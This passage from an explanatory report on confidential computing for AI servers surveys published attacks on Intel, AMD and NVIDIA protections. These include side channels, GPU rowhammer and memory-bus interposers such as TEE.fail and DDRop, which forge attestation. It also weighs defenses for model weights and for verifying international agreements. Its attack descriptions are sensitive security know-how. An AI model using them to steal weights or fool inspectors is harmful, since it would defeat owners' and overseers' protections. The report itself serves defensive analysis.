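Intel has also had to fix remote flaws. In August 2026, it released updates for the TDX module, the trusted software that manages its confidential VMs, including one for a flaw with a severity score of 7.0. Intel (2025) had earlier disclosed low-severity flaws in TDX Connect, its version of TDISP. TDX Connect should speed up confidential mode, but it also gives attackers another mechanism to probe.

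### Leaks through timing and memory access

A host can sometimes learn secrets without decrypting anything. The Skyfall attack, from researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, reads data that an AMD processor leaves in its cache when the host deliberately makes a VM fail to start. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way after changing the test VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could advance the VM in small steps until the key appeared. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to short hashes of memory addresses, which the processor uses to guess where data sits in its cache and which can be the same for two different addresses.

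A study called TDXRay presents methods for tracking which parts of memory a confidential VM accesses. AMD's *TDXRay* describes these methods as precise enough to follow individual cache lines, the small blocks in which a processor fetches memory. A program that serves a language model could be an attractive target because splitting a prompt into tokens requires looking up pieces of text in a table, so the pattern of memory accesses depends on what the user wrote.

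Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the VM can prevent such leaks by following Intel's guidance, and AMD considers them outside its threat model. The standard remedy is constant-time code, which accesses memory in the same way whatever the data. Its simplest form reads the whole table for every lookup. A thousand lookups in a one-megabyte table, read at 10 GB/s, would take a tenth of a second and noticeably delay the first token. Better methods exist, but neither chipmaker's advice includes a ready-made serving program that uses them.

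Most work on the GPUs themselves has concerned attackers who share hardware with the victim. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar accessed parts of an A6000's memory so rapidly that neighboring bits flipped. A single flip could cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80 percent to below 1 percent. Turning on the card's error correction stopped this but slowed AI inference by up to 10 percent. The researchers saw no flips on an A100, which uses the in-package type of memory found in later data-center GPUs. The attacker must also run code on the victim's GPU, which NVIDIA's confidential mode prevents by assigning each GPU to one VM at a time.

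Tenants may still share the links between GPUs. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues used delays on NVLink to identify which application was running on another GPU. Encryption hides the data on a link but not the congestion. Blackwell servers can divide their GPUs among several tenants, so the same kind of leak might be possible there. However, the researchers tested only ordinary servers, not confidential mode.

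Even a perfectly secure GPU would leave the user's network traffic exposed to analysis. Chatbots usually stream an answer a few tokens at a time, and the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets depend on the text. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or used these patterns to recognize conversations about a chosen topic on most of the 28 models they tested. A service can pad its packets, which uses more bandwidth, or send tokens in larger groups, which adds delay.

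### Why memory encryption fails against a device on the bus

Someone who can open the server has an easier route. Researchers have built interposers, small boards that fit between a memory module and its slot, and used them against both Intel's and AMD's protections. The boards work because of how these processors encrypt memory. In simplified form:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

This encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone listening on the bus can see when a value repeats at that address, even though they can't reverse the cipher. By matching repeated ciphertexts to known values, they can build a dictionary and use it to work out secrets.

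The formula also includes nothing that changes over time. If an attacker puts old ciphertext back at its original address, the processor decrypts it correctly and can't detect that it is out of date. Cryptographers call the missing guarantee freshness.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that an older Intel design for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write. That design protected only a small area of memory. A simple version for a large server might store an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte tag for every 64 bytes of data, which would add a quarter to the memory needed, or half a terabyte on a server with 2 TB. The processor would also have to check these values whenever it read memory, and protect the counters themselves from replay. Chipmakers gave up freshness to avoid this overhead, and restoring it requires new hardware.

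Four interposer attacks in 2025 and 2026 exploited these weaknesses:

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Action on the bus | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Listens | Forged attestation for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Makes two addresses share one location | Read and changed SGX memory, falsified SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Listens | Extracted keys from TDX and SEV-SNP |
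| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Discards writes | Read and changed TDX memory, forged TDX attestation |

SGX is Intel's older technology for protecting a single program instead of a whole VM. Current AI servers use DDR5 memory modules, the successor to DDR4. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, attributes both the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks to encryption without integrity or freshness protection.

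### From a forged CPU report to a false GPU check

TEE.fail first clearly demonstrated that a memory-bus attack could undermine GPU attestation. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix extracted attestation keys from CPUs and used them against NVIDIA's confidential mode (The Hacker News, 2025). SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* also reports the researchers' claim that the attack breaks GPU attestation.

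The attack requires a stolen CPU key but not the GPU's key. The attacker can use the CPU key to sign a false report about the software that relays the GPU's report, then present a valid report from a real GPU as evidence about a different machine. The user would see two valid signatures while the model ran with no protection.

TEE.fail has practical limits. The interposer only reads memory traffic, and the researchers had to slow the memory bus so that second-hand laboratory equipment could keep up, a change an alert operator might notice. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel. But Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, puts the time needed at only three minutes.

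### DDRop

The DDRop attack, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, is cheaper and harder to notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact board that runs at the memory's full speed. The parts for one system cost $159 when building ten, excluding labor and research. The attacker must control the hypervisor and BIOS, and needs one brief visit to install the board. After that, the attack runs entirely in software.

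The board drops selected writes to memory without alerting the processor, so the old ciphertext stays in place and the processor later reads it as current. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's VM.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to attack the page tables, which determine which memory each VM can access. TDX's trusted software clears a new page table before using it. If the write that clears it is dropped, the table keeps contents that the attacker prepared earlier. The attacker's own VM can then reach any address in the server's memory, including the records TDX keeps about other VMs.

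The researchers used this access to switch a victim's VM into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore the original records, leaving the victim's attestation unchanged. Each attempt at the switch had a 50 percent chance of success, so if attempts are independent, at least one of five would succeed about 97 percent of the time. The researchers also used the access to replace the launch measurement of a VM they controlled with that of a trusted one.

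The forged measurement is the greater danger to an AI company, because a rogue VM with the approved measurement could pass the CPU check and receive the decryption key for a model's weights. The attacker would not have to attack the GPU or any VM already running.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode adds a stronger check on memory. It prevents the switch to debug mode, because that attack alters data under another VM's key, but not the forged measurement, because the attacker's own VM uses its own key throughout. De Meulemeester and colleagues also report interference with protected VMs on AMD's SEV-SNP, but demonstrated the attestation forgery only on TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), citing the researchers, calls DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

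### Attacks that chipmakers exclude

The researchers told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing. Both companies had already said that their products do not promise to stop interposers. AMD said in its response to TEE.fail, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that it planned no mitigations. Intel also treated the attack as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). After Battering RAM, Intel recommended cryptographic integrity as additional protection against attacks that make two addresses share one location, but DDRop shows the limits of that advice.

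NVIDIA's threat model for confidential GPUs includes a device inserted between the CPU and its memory modules, which is what these attacks use. But NVIDIA depends on Intel and AMD for protection against such a device, and neither promises it. A customer who read only NVIDIA's documents could therefore expect more protection than the whole server provides. These studies did not test NVIDIA's own Vera CPUs, so they do not show whether a Rubin rack has the same weakness.

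The chipmakers' position is reasonable if the data center is well guarded. *TEE Anchor* observes that cloud companies' machines are harder to attack with interposers because the attacker needs physical access, and it proposes that organizations vouch for the machines they run. However, this brings back some of the trust in the operator that confidential computing was meant to remove. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders among the ways an attacker could gain access.

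AMD has occasionally fixed attacks outside its stated threat model. In December 2025 it released firmware fixes for a physical attack on its security co-processor, although its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as out of scope. Firmware can't supply the missing freshness, however, and Kovacs reports that the Battering RAM researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could repair the flaw they used.

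### Unencrypted memory inside the GPU package

An interposer can't reach a GPU's memory in the same way, because that memory is sealed inside the chip package instead of plugged into a slot. NVIDIA relies on this when it leaves the memory unencrypted.

Laboratories that investigate faulty chips regularly open chip packages, but reading memory from a working GPU would be much harder. Each memory stack has more than a thousand data connections, all much finer than those on a circuit board, and an attacker would have to tap them without stopping the GPU or disturbing its cooling. No public demonstration of this on a data-center GPU is easy to find. NVIDIA's assumption therefore seems sound against a technician with an hour in the server room, but no published test justifies relying on it against a state with hundreds of chips to practice on.

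Some attacks work without tapping the memory. In *BarraCUDA* (2025), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered a neural network's weights from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards, showing that signals can escape a closed package. The method may not scale to a frontier model on a server, which has far more weights and runs on much larger chips.

An owner might also want the GPU's identity key more than the contents of its memory, because the key would let another machine answer attestation requests as if it were that GPU. Extracting the key from the fuses could destroy the GPU. A government with thousands of GPUs could accept that loss, though a thief with only one might not. Each GPU has its own key, so the owner would have to repeat the extraction for every chip, and NVIDIA could revoke a stolen key if it found out about the theft.

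Some chip designers already treat attacks through the package as a practical concern. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building in protection for the back of the silicon, apparently in its programmable Versal line and not its AI accelerators.

Encrypting the GPU's memory would add a second layer of protection, but the encryption circuits would have to be very fast. A B300 can move about 8 terabytes per second to and from its memory, more than four times the 1.8 terabytes per second that Blackwell encrypts on NVLink. Encryption without freshness would have the same weakness that interposers exploit in CPUs, but the counters and tags needed for freshness would use some of the memory and bandwidth that limit decoding.

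### An owner deceiving an inspector

An owner who wants to mislead an inspector controls the host and can open the server at any time. An interposer attack in a guarded cloud data center requires luck or bribery, but this owner could carry one out for a few hundred dollars. An inspector therefore can't rely on a CPU's report alone to learn which training software the owner has started. The GPU's report is harder to forge, but it covers firmware and settings, not the workload.

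*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND study, identifies six largely independent approaches that states could eventually use to check one another's large AI projects. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programs. The study warns that some of the technology has not yet been built or stress-tested.

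DDRop strengthens the case for using several approaches. If an owner forged a CPU's report, an independent monitor on the network or power supply could still reveal activity that the report left out. This works only if the approaches do not share a weak point, since two monitoring programs that both relied on TDX attestation would both fail if it were broken.

O'Gara and colleagues want new tests of existing chip features before anyone relies on them to protect against the chips' owners. Ansari would settle for hardware that reliably shows when someone has tampered with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a secure enclosure around the accelerator and an auditable processor that monitors how the owner uses the accelerator. The enclosure would be a stronger physical barrier, making it difficult to attach an interposer or open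 the package unnoticed.

Banks already use tamper-responding enclosures for the devices that hold their cryptographic keys, but an AI accelerator is harder to enclose. It can give off a kilowatt or more of heat, which has to escape through the barrier, and technicians need to replace failed parts. An enclosure that covered only the GPU would also leave the CPU's memory open to attack. The enclosure could have little effect on speed because it does not process any data, but repairs would take longer and the server would probably cost more.

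Independent testing matters politically as well as technically, because a rival government has little reason to trust secret firmware from an American company, and an American inspector has just as little reason to trust a foreign chip. Both would need to examine the design and attack real samples. DDRop's schematics, firmware and code are public, so other laboratories can repeat the work. Accelerator makers have not offered comparable access to most of their firmware. Testing would also need to begin years before an agreement took effect, because fixing some flaws would require a new chip.

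### Protecting model weights

AI companies mainly need to know how much these features help against theft. The most influential review, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), identifies 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defines five security levels, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most capable states' highest-priority operations. Its main recommendations include confidential computing, which protects weights while they are in use. The report describes this as harder to implement than its other priorities, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, allowing fewer people to access them, and hiring outside teams to attempt a theft.

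Confidential computing fits RAND's approach because it reduces the number of people and programs that can read the weights. But attackers still have many other ways to reach the weights. For example, a flaw in the approved serving program could expose them from inside the confidential VM.

In 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems*, which sets out design principles and risks for serving models with confidential computing. It covers accelerators that have their own confidential mode and those that depend on trusted software on the CPU. The second kind matters for companies with several types of chip, but it relies even more on the CPU protections that researchers keep breaking. A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, is working out how an AI company could reach RAND's highest security level, which current commercial practice falls well short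 of.

Limiting outgoing traffic can reinforce encryption with little loss of speed, because a chatbot's text takes up far less bandwidth than its weights. If a separate device limited a server's outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, a thief who had defeated the confidential VM would still need about 4.6 days to send out 400 GB of weights. This would give the company time to notice, but would not stop someone from carrying away a disk.

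### Protections by attacker

In the table below, "stops" means that no published attack of that kind defeats the protection on a correctly configured and updated machine. The middle column assumes that the attacker controls the host and also makes a short visit.

| Protection | Hostile host, remote only | Brief physical access | Owner deceiving an inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Raises cost; signed versions can have flaws | Raises cost | Raises cost |
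| Confidential VM | Raises cost; researchers keep finding flaws | Does not address; chipmakers exclude interposers | Does not address |
| Attestation of the GPU alone | Raises cost; a host can relay a real report | Raises cost; same weakness | Raises cost; the owner may extract a key |
| Attestation of CPU and GPU together | Raises cost | Does not address forged CPU evidence | Does not address forged CPU evidence |
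| Firewall around unencrypted GPU memory | Stops direct reads | Raises cost; fails if the VM falls | Raises cost; the owner can open packages |
| Encrypted commands and CPU–GPU copies | Stops reading and alteration, but not traffic analysis | Raises cost; stops a PCIe tap but not an attack on the VM's memory | Does not address; the owner chooses the commands |
| NVLink encryption on Blackwell and Rubin | Stops reading by the switches | Stops a tap on the link | Does not address |
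| Network encryption in the card | Does not address a host that controls the card | Stops a tap on the cable | Does not address |
| Signed telemetry, if a GPU supported it | Would stop altered readings | Raises cost; sensors remain exposed | Raises cost; the owner can falsify what sensors measure |
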